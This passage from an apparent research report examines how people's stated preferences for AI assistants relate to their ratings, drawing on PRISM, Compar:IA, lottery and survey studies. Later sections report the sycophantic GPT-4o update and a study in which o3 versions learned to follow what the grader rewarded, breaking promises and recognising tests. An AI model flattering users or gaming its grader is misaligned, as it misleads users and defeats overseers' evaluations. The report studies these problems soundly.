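Unlike a more pleasant intonation, which leaves an interpreter's words unchanged, extra length may add useful content to an answer. The typical PRISM answer had 57 words, and many people probably wanted more. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and found that 24 percent of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, while 7 percent asked for shorter ones. If most people want more detail and rate answers higher for it, their ratings match what they ask for. The questionnaire didn't ask about length, much as Kurz's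 list left out keeping up with the speaker.

Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. This could be a halo effect, where length makes people trust the facts more. But "factual" and "informative" were in the same survey item, and longer answers often are more informative. A separate item about whether the answer was true would have been more useful.

Newer ratings also favour length and formatting. On Compar:IA, a site run by the French government, people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French votes from the site's July 2026 release, covering 116 models. They estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rose with each feature, holding the other features and the models constant. The following chances of winning are newly calculated from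 those estimates and assume two answers that would otherwise be equally likely to win.

| One standard deviation more of | Increase in the odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |

These advantages are small, but they add up over many votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the measured features, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. Models that used a lot of formatting fell. The adjusted ranking did not clearly agree better with outside tests of the models' abilities, which it should have done if the adjustment had removed only bias, so they recommend publishing both rankings. Adjusting for length can also penalise an answer for being complete.

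According to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the data, some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. Skimming could also help explain why bold text mattered less in conversations that continued past the first answer, although people who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't.

Other evidence suggests that people don't simply choose the longer text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for length in another set of human choices, though length alone could not distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was the longer one 99.3 percent of the time, but the human judges picked the better one only 66.9 percent of the time. Some of the judges later compared pairs with the length difference reversed, but according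 to *JudgmentBench*, even this could not separate a preference for length from a preference for quality.

The closest parallel to the Granada videos is an experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). The researchers altered one feature of an answer at a time (its structure, jargon, length or flattery) and had 300 people per study compare the result with the original. They also tested vagueness, using different judges because the questions required specialist knowledge. In one example, most of the people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while AI models trained to predict human preferences ranked a vague answer that covered more ground higher. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a model trained on people's ratings can rank an answer highly that the raters themselves would reject.

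### Three ways to measure safety

To test whether people who say they care more about an attribute also give it more weight in their ratings, a researcher has to measure that attribute in the answers. Chen and colleagues did this in three ways, which are easiest to explain using safety as an example.

Their text proxy for safety counts phrases such as "seek professional help" and words such as "risk". The count can be high for a dangerous answer and zero for a safe one, such as a pancake recipe. In PRISM, people did not judge answers with more caution phrases to be safer.

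The next measure combines all 12 text features, weighted to best predict how safe participants had judged their chosen answers to be. If people perceive well-organised answers as safer, organisation counts towards safety, whether or not it should.

For the last measure, Chen and colleagues ignored the answer's text and used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote it. If those participants had found a model's answers safe, all its answers got a high safety score. The researchers built the fitted combinations and the perception scores from a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so no participant's own perceptions contributed to the scores used to analyse their ratings.

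In the researchers' planned test with text proxies, people who considered an attribute relatively important gave its proxy an average of 0.09 points more weight, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers later put all three measures into the same equation. The table shows how many more points of weight an attribute had, averaged over the seven attributes, when a person's relative priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

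| Measure of the attribute | Extra weight | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | ±0.18 |
| Fitted combination of features | 0.33 | ±0.27 |
| Other people's perception of the model | 0.85 | ±0.45 |

Stated priorities predicted what people rewarded when the researchers measured the attributes as people perceived them. People who said they cared about safety tended to favour models that other people found safe, but did not tend to favour answers with more warnings. The lens model would predict this.

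The extra weight differed among the seven attributes. It was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for coherence, but only 0.31 for creativity and 0.17 for reflecting the person's values. The low weight for values makes sense, because other people's opinions of whether a model reflects their own values are of little use to someone with different values.

Models that people found helpful also seemed factual, safe and well written, and the scores for different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. The perception scores might therefore measure only how good a model is in general. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed general quality from the scores, and the extra weight fell to 0.29 but remained significant. When they matched each priority with the wrong attribute, such as safety with creativity, the average effect disappeared. Both checks suggest that people were responding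 to specific attributes. Still, averages over many people are steadier than features of a single answer, which may explain part of the gap between the measures. The fitted combinations predicted new perceptions poorly, so their middling result is hard to interpret.

However, the result doesn't show that someone who ranks factuality above coherence also gives factuality more weight when rating answers, so the delivery view could still be right about that.

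### Requests for shorter answers

Chen and colleagues also used participants' free comments, in which many had mentioned length unprompted. For each rated conversation, they calculated how often the participant had asked for shorter rather than longer answers in other conversations. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

The weight on length was an estimated 6.16 points lower for someone who had asked for shorter answers in all her other conversations than for someone who had asked in none of them. Subtracting that from the average weight of 5.56 leaves about −0.6, so a person that consistent would hardly care about length or would slightly prefer short answers. Few people were nearly that consistent. When the analysis used only earlier conversations, so that the comments came before the ratings they predicted, the weight was 3.50 points lower, which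 was still significant.

How people prioritized the seven attributes relative to one another did not help predict how much weight they gave to length when rating answers. This isn't surprising, since someone who says she wants factual and informative answers could mean two precise sentences or a full page.

Oddly, requests about length had no detectable relation to how much length affected people's choices in the same conversation. This may be because people commented after choosing an answer. Someone who has just picked a long answer is more likely to complain about its length than someone who picked a short one, which would hide a general preference for brevity. Chen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and their search for comments missed about four in five of the requests that a human coder found. The finding needs repeating with a direct question about length.

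People's explanations for their choices were less useful for this purpose. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was helpful usually also rated it as helpful, but their explanations were only weakly related to the answer's length, use of lists or other measured features. They may have been reporting a real impression without knowing what produced it, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. They may also have worked out the reason afterwards, since they gave the rating and the explanation together at the end of the conversation.

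### Why stated priorities hardly improve a forecast

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would score higher. A general model with no information about the person got 65.8 percent of pairs right. The researchers added information about the person from several sources, one at a time.

| Information added | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Comments on length and format in other conversations | +0.13 |
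| The person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, using perceived attributes | +0.02 |
| Weights estimated from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, using text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A better general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Using the best personal information would fix about one forecast per 1,000 pairs, while using the better general model would fix about 11. Only the gain from comments was clearly above zero, and it could still be due to luck because there were so many comparisons.

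The gain is so small because people's priorities only slightly change the scores they give. Suppose two models differ by one standard deviation in how safe people find them, and Ana's stated priority for safety is one standard deviation above average. Her priority then widens the gap between the scores she gives them by 0.88 points. In a typical PRISM conversation, the best and worst answers were 52 points apart, so this will rarely change which answer she prefers.

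People still differ in what they want. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight of length in people's ratings averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people (both in units of each person's own spread of scores). If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 gives longer answers lower scores (a new calculation from those figures). But identifying those people is difficult. When the researchers estimated each participant's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. Six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably, which is also why people's own ratings were no better than their questionnaires for forecasting.

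### Sixty readers with a hundred choices each

Observing people might work better with more choices from each person. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers filled in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one extract from each of 100 pairs. The extracts were 150 words long and came from novels, poems, amateur stories and AI models. An AI model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 percent accuracy. The best model that used survey answers reached 62 to 63 percent.

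That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of observing people. The researchers tested the first model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best test score. If they did this separately for each set of ten choices, luck could have raised the score considerably. Someone who guessed the same ten pairs by coin toss in ten independent attempts would average 74 percent on the best attempt (a new calculation). The ten versions of the model were not independent, so the real boost must have been smaller. But a simpler method without this selection reached only about 62 percent from the same 90 choices, no better than the best model using the survey.

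The survey model's accuracy doesn't show that the survey answers helped. The model also learned from many readers' choices, and Chung and colleagues don't report how well it would have done without the survey. Some of its success may come from tastes that most readers share, such as a liking for suspense and vivid description.

Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have missed what mattered to readers when they chose, that 60 readers may be too few, or that stated and actual preferences may conflict. The survey's wording supports the first explanation, because the survey asked how important a gripping plot and rich characters were, and 150 words rarely contain enough of either. A reader can truthfully report loving intricate plots without that answer helping to predict which of two paragraphs they will prefer.

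### The same people two years later

In a September 2025 experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, the descriptions of a good AI assistant they had written in 2023. Although far more of them now used AI every day, 92 percent agreed that their description still reflected what they wanted. This counts against the idea that people make up their preferences each time someone asks. The test was lenient, though, because people have some reason to agree with their own words. Asking participants to write a new description first would have been a stricter test.

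The participants then compared four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one version on everyone's PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. The third had no such training, and the fourth received a written profile of the user.

| Version | Chosen as the best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted to the individual | 31.8% |
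| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| Given a written profile of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings. Adjusting to the individual added little, as it did in Chen and colleagues' forecasts. The models were small by today's standards, and Kirk and colleagues expect written profiles to work better with the best models.

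Length again explains much of the result. The two trained versions' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 262 for the version with a profile. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, a 93-character difference should multiply the odds by about 1.52, and people chose the version trained on everyone's ratings 1.61 times as often as the one with a profile (a new calculation). After the researchers adjusted for length, the version with a profile was no longer significantly worse than the untrained one in people's choices and rankings. But longer answers may also have been better in ways nobody measured, so this doesn't prove that the profiles were harmless.

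An AI grader scored the conversations for other traits. After controlling for length, each extra point out of ten for specificity was associated with people's ratings being 4.9 points higher out of 100. The difference was 2.3 points for sycophancy (flattery and too much agreement) and 1.1 for attempts to build a relationship with the user. The trained versions showed more of all three traits than the others.

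Nobody had asked the participants to rate the importance of flattery. In 2023, many wrote that they wanted an assistant to be factual, and many also wanted it to seem human. Their taste for warmth may therefore be consistent with what they asked for. Flattery is harder to reconcile with a request for facts, but people may not notice they are being flattered and may think the assistant agrees with them for good reasons. Kirk and colleagues worry that training on such ratings rewards traits people enjoy for a few minutes and might regret over months. Their experiment took less than an hour on average, so it couldn't test for later regret.

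Participants both rated and ranked the four conversations in each trial, which gives an idea of how accurate any prediction could be. Their ratings and rankings put about 79 percent of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties (calculated for this report from the agreement score in Kirk and colleagues). Even a perfect questionnaire can't predict people's choices better than they agree with themselves. Chen and colleagues' 65.8 percent comes from different answers and isn't strictly comparable, but there seems to be room for improvement.

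### Customer reviews and AI summaries

People can also misjudge how much an AI's answer influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 Americans consider four Amazon products for a friend. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, then the other. After each step, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. Wang and colleagues measured a source's influence by how far these ratings moved towards it right after participants read it.

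Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, although it had the larger influence in 27 to 28 percent. Their rankings agreed with the measured influence in about two thirds of cases. In most of the other cases, people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they rely on AI summaries. Their measure of influence makes this less certain, because it gives more weight to whatever people read first. If a favourable summary raises someone's rating from 3 to 4 and favourable reviews then leave it at 4, the measure attributes the whole increase to the summary, even if the reviews convinced her. She could truthfully say the reviews were more helpful. Reading order made a large difference to the summaries' measured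 influence but little difference to that of the reviews.

The two-thirds agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. If the summary really had the larger influence in only 27 or 28 percent of cases, always answering "the reviews" would have been right, or at least not wrong, in the other 72 or 73 percent. (The reported figures are not quite consistent. People wrongly ranked the reviews higher in about 28 percent of cases, which would mean that those who ranked the summary higher were almost never right. Yet people ranked the summary higher in 15.6 percent of all cases, and wrongly in only about 5 percent.) A weak correlation between helpfulness rankings and influence, about equally strong for summaries and reviews, is better evidence that people had some idea of what had influenced them.

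### Which interpreting results recur

When asked in general what they want, users of AI assistants rank content first, as conference delegates do for interpreting. Their ratings also reflect features that the questionnaire left out. Users know something about how they differ from other people, as Collados Aís's natural scientists did about intonation.

The evidence is less clear on whether presentation changes how accurate people think an AI's answer is, as hesitation did for interpretations in Garzone's study. The closest result is from a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite. People in that study overestimated how factual assertive answers were. A confident tone may make a written answer seem more accurate, as fluency does for an interpretation. The PRISM results on length can't settle the question, because the longer answers also differed in content.

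Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with bold text. They could give one group an answer that uses it and another group the same words without it, then ask both how accurate the answer is. This would be the written counterpart of changing only the pitch of an interpreter's voice. Telling half of each group that an expert had checked the facts would help explain any effect, as it would for Garzone's tapes.

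None of these studies of AI assistants tested what people learned from the answers. Headings and bold text may help readers find and remember the main point, in which case it makes sense to reward them, or they may only make an answer look well organised. A comprehension test like those used in interpreting studies could show which. The studies also didn't have experts rate the same answers as ordinary users, so they can't show whether knowing a subject makes people less likely to be swayed by presentation.

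All of Chen and colleagues' results come from late-2023 models, whose answers had a length limit and ended mid-sentence 13 percent of the time. Coherence and relevance probably vary less among current models and so explain less of the ratings. Length might also matter less, since an extra sentence adds more to a 50-word answer than to a 500-word one. In the more recent Compar:IA votes, length and formatting are still associated with winning, but the site did not ask voters beforehand what they wanted, so its data can't show whether current users get what they ask for.

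## How to ask people what an AI assistant should do

A developer can learn what people want from an assistant by asking them or by watching what they choose. Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches in their lottery experiment. Participants earned money from choices that an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, made for them, so they had good reason to instruct it well. They could also look back at their own 13 choices while writing the instructions.

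| What the AI model knew about the person | New choices it forecast correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries with an easy answer | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI model wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices did slightly better than instructions. The instructions improved forecasts by 6 points and all 13 choices improved them by 9, a difference of about 0.4 more correct forecasts out of 13. Choices also took little effort to collect, since two choices between lotteries without an obvious winner forecast about as well as the instructions did. Two choices with an obvious winner did worse, presumably because most people answer an easy question the same way.

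The problem with people's instructions seems to be how people write them. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's choices, they predicted about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's own averaged 239, so people probably left out a lot that they could have put into words. But Claude needed the choices to write its instructions, and not every model writes them equally well. Those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached only 71 percent, no better than people's own.

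Choices were the better predictor for 46 percent of people and instructions for 28 percent, with a tie for the rest. Few people could tell which method worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which of the two agents should decide for them, 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. With about 195 people, the margin of error is 7 points, so they may have had a little insight. Users who could choose on a settings page between describing their taste and demonstrating it would still often pick the worse method.

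### Why lotteries are an easy case

People choosing between lotteries can see every chance and payment on the screen, but people choosing between two answers about a medicine have to infer which is true from how the answers read. The lottery result is therefore not evidence about the halo effect or misleading cues.

Ellis and Huang also treated people's later choices as the correct answers. If someone writes "don't flatter me" and then keeps choosing flattering responses, they would count her instruction as bad, although it may be what she wants on reflection. They mention such cases, including answers people give because they sound respectable, as a problem for future research.

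Two choices are also unlikely to be enough for text, because answers differ in length, tone, detail, layout and many other ways, whereas a person's attitude to risk explains much of how she chooses between lotteries. PRISM participants rated about 21 answers each, and Chen and colleagues still could not improve their forecasts by learning each person's weights from those ratings. There is good evidence that choices work better than instructions for lotteries, but that they would for assistants is a reasonable guess, and the number of choices needed is unknown.

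### Questions about things people can see

In PRISM, people's requests for shorter or longer answers helped predict how much length affected their ratings, but their general priorities did not. Developers should therefore ask about features that people can see in an answer. "How long should an answer to this question be?" is more useful than "How important is it that answers are concise?", because of two people who both want concise answers, one may mean 40 words and the other 200.

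The evidence for this is moderate for length and weak for everything else. Participants who mentioned formatting seemed to give lists and headings more weight, but the result was not significant. Chen and colleagues recommend asking directly about visible features but have not tested this. The PRISM requests were also comments on answers people had just read, so a question on a settings page might work less well.

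One advantage of asking people is that their answers are fairly stable. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations in half, the reasons people gave for their choices correlated between the halves at 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the attribute. The weights estimated from their ratings hardly correlated. But a stable reason isn't necessarily true, because someone can give the same respectable reason every time.

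The order of the questions may matter less than Macdonald feared. PRISM presented its questions about importance in random order, and an item's position changed its average by at most 1.4 points out of 100. Shuffling the questions is easy, so a developer may as well do it.

### Minimum standards and trade-offs

A weighted sum lets a strength in one quality make up for any weakness in another. Suppose accuracy and clarity count equally. An answer that scores 4 for accuracy and 10 for clarity gets 7 overall and beats one that scores 8 and 5, which gets 6.5. For a question about the dose of a medicine, nobody would want the first answer. With a minimum of 6 for accuracy, it drops out before anyone adds up the scores:

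choose the answer with the highest Σ bₖxₖ among those where xₖ ≥ mₖ for every k

Here mₖ is the lowest acceptable score on criterion k, and the other letters mean the same as before. Finding m and b takes two kinds of question. To find m, a developer can ask what would make an answer unusable, however good it was otherwise. To find b, she has to offer a trade-off, such as an answer that lists its sources but is twice as long. The question "How important is accuracy?" mixes the two, which may be why people call nearly everything important.

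Ellis and Huang give an example of an instruction that leaves out a trade-off. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and it books one with an extremely long layover. The traveller did want a low price, but she hadn't said how long a layover she would accept to get it.

The evidence for separating the questions is indirect and comes from interpreting. Examiners mentioned some aspects of a performance only to criticize them, and listeners in focus groups seemed to stop paying attention to the content once the delivery was bad enough. No experiment has compared a specification with minimum standards to one without them, so separating the questions is a sensible precaution rather than an established result.

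### Pairs that differ in one feature

When two answers differ in several ways, a person's choice between them doesn't show which difference led to it. Changing one feature at a time solves this, as it did in the Vienna study of intonation. This is the best-supported way to find out whether a feature affects ratings, because it doesn't depend on people knowing their own reasons.

Changing how something is presented without changing its content is harder with text than with sound. An editor can make a speaker's intonation flatter without changing the words, but can't double the length of an answer without adding something. Bold text, headings, paragraph order and an opening compliment are easy to change without altering the claims. For length, the best a developer can do is have someone check that both versions make the same claims.

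Side-by-side comparison also exaggerates differences, as it did when listeners heard a lively interpreter before a monotonous one. So some people should see and rate only one version. If the heading that wins most comparisons makes no difference to those ratings, users probably won't notice it much.

A single pair of answers is weak evidence of what an individual prefers. Suppose Ana prefers short answers and picks the shorter one 80 percent of the time. One pair would give the wrong impression of her taste 20 percent of the time, the majority of three pairs 10 percent, and the majority of five 6 percent. Testing six features with five pairs each takes 30 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of one person but easy to spread over a few hundred people if the aim is a good default for everyone.

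### Someone else should check accuracy

Garzone's listeners rated an interpreter's fidelity three points lower when the interpreter hesitated, so a developer who asks users how accurate an answer is may get a rating of its style. The best supported recommendation is to avoid relying on users' accuracy ratings for anything they can't check, because several experiments in interpreting found the same error.

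Experts should check accuracy against the sources, since even professional interpreters miss errors when they only listen. Chen and colleagues add that the experts should not know how users rated the answers or what those users said they valued. Otherwise the experts may judge a popular answer too leniently.

Users are still the right people to say whether an answer helped them, but they may be wrong about whether they understood it. A few questions about its content will show whether they did.

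### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

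In an invented example, flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 2 points and raises its score from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings by 3. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, flattery lowers the overall score by 1.5 points (0.9 × −2 + 0.1 × 3). If the main signal's weight falls to 50 percent, flattery raises the overall score by half a point, and training will produce more of it.

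OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. It had no test for flattery at the time, although its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

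The best argument for having written criteria is that the criterion was right in this case when the ratings were wrong. But the criterion was OpenAI's own, so we can't conclude that users' stated criteria would have done better. It is also unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

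Users' feedback also helped alert OpenAI over that weekend. So ratings can help detect flattery, but ratings from a brief trial may miss it. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to hold back a release over such doubts even when user tests look good. A developer could also ask the same people again after a few weeks of use.

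### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Following ratings has another danger, which grows with training. When a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's answers during training, the model may learn either to do what its developers intend or to work out what the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. According to the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then got a coding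 task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the first set did not make it less honest. It became honest only when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said its developers preferred the opposite.

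These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used, and the grader wasn't a crowd of users. The result still matters for preference specifications, because if a grader rewards pleasant answers, adding "be accurate" to the specification may do little. The model may follow the grader instead. If the same grader both trains and tests the model, a good score can't show whether the model follows the specification or the grader. Højmark and colleagues also print examples in which a model recognised the test and sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. They picked the examples for effect, but a developer should assume that a capable model may notice an obvious test.

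### Whether stated ideals say anything

Stated ideals, like ratings, are a flawed guide to what an assistant should do. PRISM participants put helpfulness, factuality and good writing first. A specification based on those answers would add little, because every developer already wants an assistant with these qualities. People may also name these ideals because they sound respectable, as delegates may have done when they put fidelity first.

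Companies' principles can have the same fault. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that few people would disagree with any of these values and that they often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

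Ellis and Huang's lottery results support that criticism. Two easy choices added 3 points to the forecast, and two harder ones added about 6. Asking people whether they approve of honesty is like asking them an easy lottery question. The question becomes informative when honesty has a downside, for instance when a user shows the assistant a poem she has already sent to a publisher.

Despite this objection, some of what people say is informative. The written instructions in the lottery experiment improved the forecasts, and requests about length were somewhat related to later ratings. In both cases, people were talking about a decision they had faced or an answer they had read. Little is known about how much the tendency to give respectable answers distorts what people say about assistants.

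### OpenAI's survey of the public

OpenAI has tried to turn public opinion into rules for its models by asking people for both choices and reasons. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable. They did not have to read the Model Spec first. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

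OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model, GPT-5 Thinking, on data about human preferences, so the model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Having the model rank the answers again with no Spec, or with a deliberately different one, would show how much the Spec contributed. The Spec's wording is also open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could lead to quite different rankings depending on how it is read.

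OpenAI derived new rules from the disagreements in two ways. In the automated method, an AI model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can handle far more responses.

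OpenAI adopted some of the changes and deferred or rejected others. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. This check is the step most worth adding, because many different rules could produce the same ranking of four answers. Participants also judged each behaviour by itself. Someone could approve of erotica for adults without considering how the assistant would keep it from children, so the survey collected opinions on individual cases but few on trade-offs.

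The survey is especially useful because each person gave rankings, reasons and criteria for the same answers. OpenAI published the data, so researchers could test whether the criteria a person wrote for some prompts predict how that person ranked the answers to other prompts.

### When instructions and choices disagree

An assistant that knows both what a user has asked for and what she usually chooses needs a rule for cases where the two conflict. The new Model Spec, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one. A new part explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

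In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against following instructions only literally, seeking immediate approval, or privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but she still decides whether to send it.

The lottery experiment gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by putting instructions first. Forecasts from choices were right in 74 percent of cases, and forecasts from instructions in 71 percent. The two differed in 25 percent of cases. Each case had only two options, so one forecast was always right when they differed. The choices must therefore have been right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements and the instructions in 11 (a new calculation). Always following the instructions would mean about 3 fewer correct choices in every 100. That loss seems acceptable in exchange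 for an assistant whose behaviour the user can read and correct, at least where mistakes do little harm.

Current models don't consistently favour one kind of information over the other. When Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds, Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of disagreements and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. These results predate the new Spec, but a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The company is also asking the public where they disagree with the Spec.

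### A worked example

Suppose a city's housing office wants an assistant to answer tenants' questions about repairs, deposits and eviction notices. The procedure below uses the methods above. The sample sizes and results are invented, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Interview 20 tenants about the last time they needed advice. Ask what they were trying to do, what they were told and what was missing. Don't show them a list of criteria yet. Some will bring up things the office would have left out, such as whether they could show the answer to a landlord.

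2. Ask what would make an answer unusable. Tenants might say that it used legal terms without explaining them. The office's lawyers set the standards tenants can't judge, for example that an answer about an eviction notice must give the correct deadline.

3. Show 200 other tenants a real question with answers of 60, 150 and 400 words and ask which length they would want. Repeat this with a more serious question, because someone who wants 60 words about a dripping tap may want 400 about an eviction. Ask about trade-offs in the same way, for instance whether they would read an extra paragraph to learn which law applies.

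4. Give each of these tenants 12 pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as headings, an expression of sympathy or a confident tone. Lawyers first confirm that both versions make the same claims. Leave out pairs that nearly everyone decides the same way in a pilot. Repeat two pairs later with the order reversed to see how often people contradict themselves, and have a separate group rate single answers.

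5. Write the specification. An AI model can draft it from the choices and comments, but a person should edit it into rules that someone could check. "Put the deadline in the first sentence" is such a rule, and "be clear" isn't. List the minimum standards first, then the defaults that a tenant can change by asking.

6. Take the draft back to some of the tenants, with examples of answers it would produce, including cases where two rules conflict. Ask whether this is what they meant. Where their choices contradict what they said, show them both and let them decide. A tenant who asked for plain facts but always chose the sympathetic version may be happy to have both.

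7. Check whether the specification forecasts anything. Hold back three of each tenant's pairs from step 4 while writing it, and have an AI model predict those choices with and without the specification. If it does no better with it, the rules are probably too vague or concern things that tenants don't notice.

8. Test the assistant on new questions with people who took no part in the earlier steps. Four hundred tenants each compare one answer from the old assistant with one from the new, without knowing which is which, then answer two questions about what they should do next. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on the share who prefer the new assistant is about 5 points. Two lawyers, who don't see the tenants' choices, check 300 answers from each version.

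For the last step, the lawyers also need a short note on what each question tests. OpenAI does something similar when it tests its models against the Spec, and found that such notes made its AI grader more accurate for little extra work. For some questions, the pleasing answer should differ from the correct one. For example, a tenant might write that he has stopped paying rent because the heating is broken and ask the assistant to confirm that he is in the right, in a city where tenants may not legally withhold rent for that reason. These questions should read like ordinary ones, and the model that scored answers during training should not judge the answers to them.

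The office should decide in advance what counts as a failure. Suppose 58 percent of tenants prefer the new assistant, but the lawyers find serious errors in 6 percent of its answers, compared with 2 percent for the old one. The 4-point difference exceeds its margin of error of about 3 points, so the new assistant fails however much tenants like it. If the lawyers find that most of the errors come from short answers that leave out an exception, the office would make the answers to such questions longer and repeat the test with new questions. Once a version passes, the office should contact the same tenants a month later to ask whether they acted on the answer and what happened.
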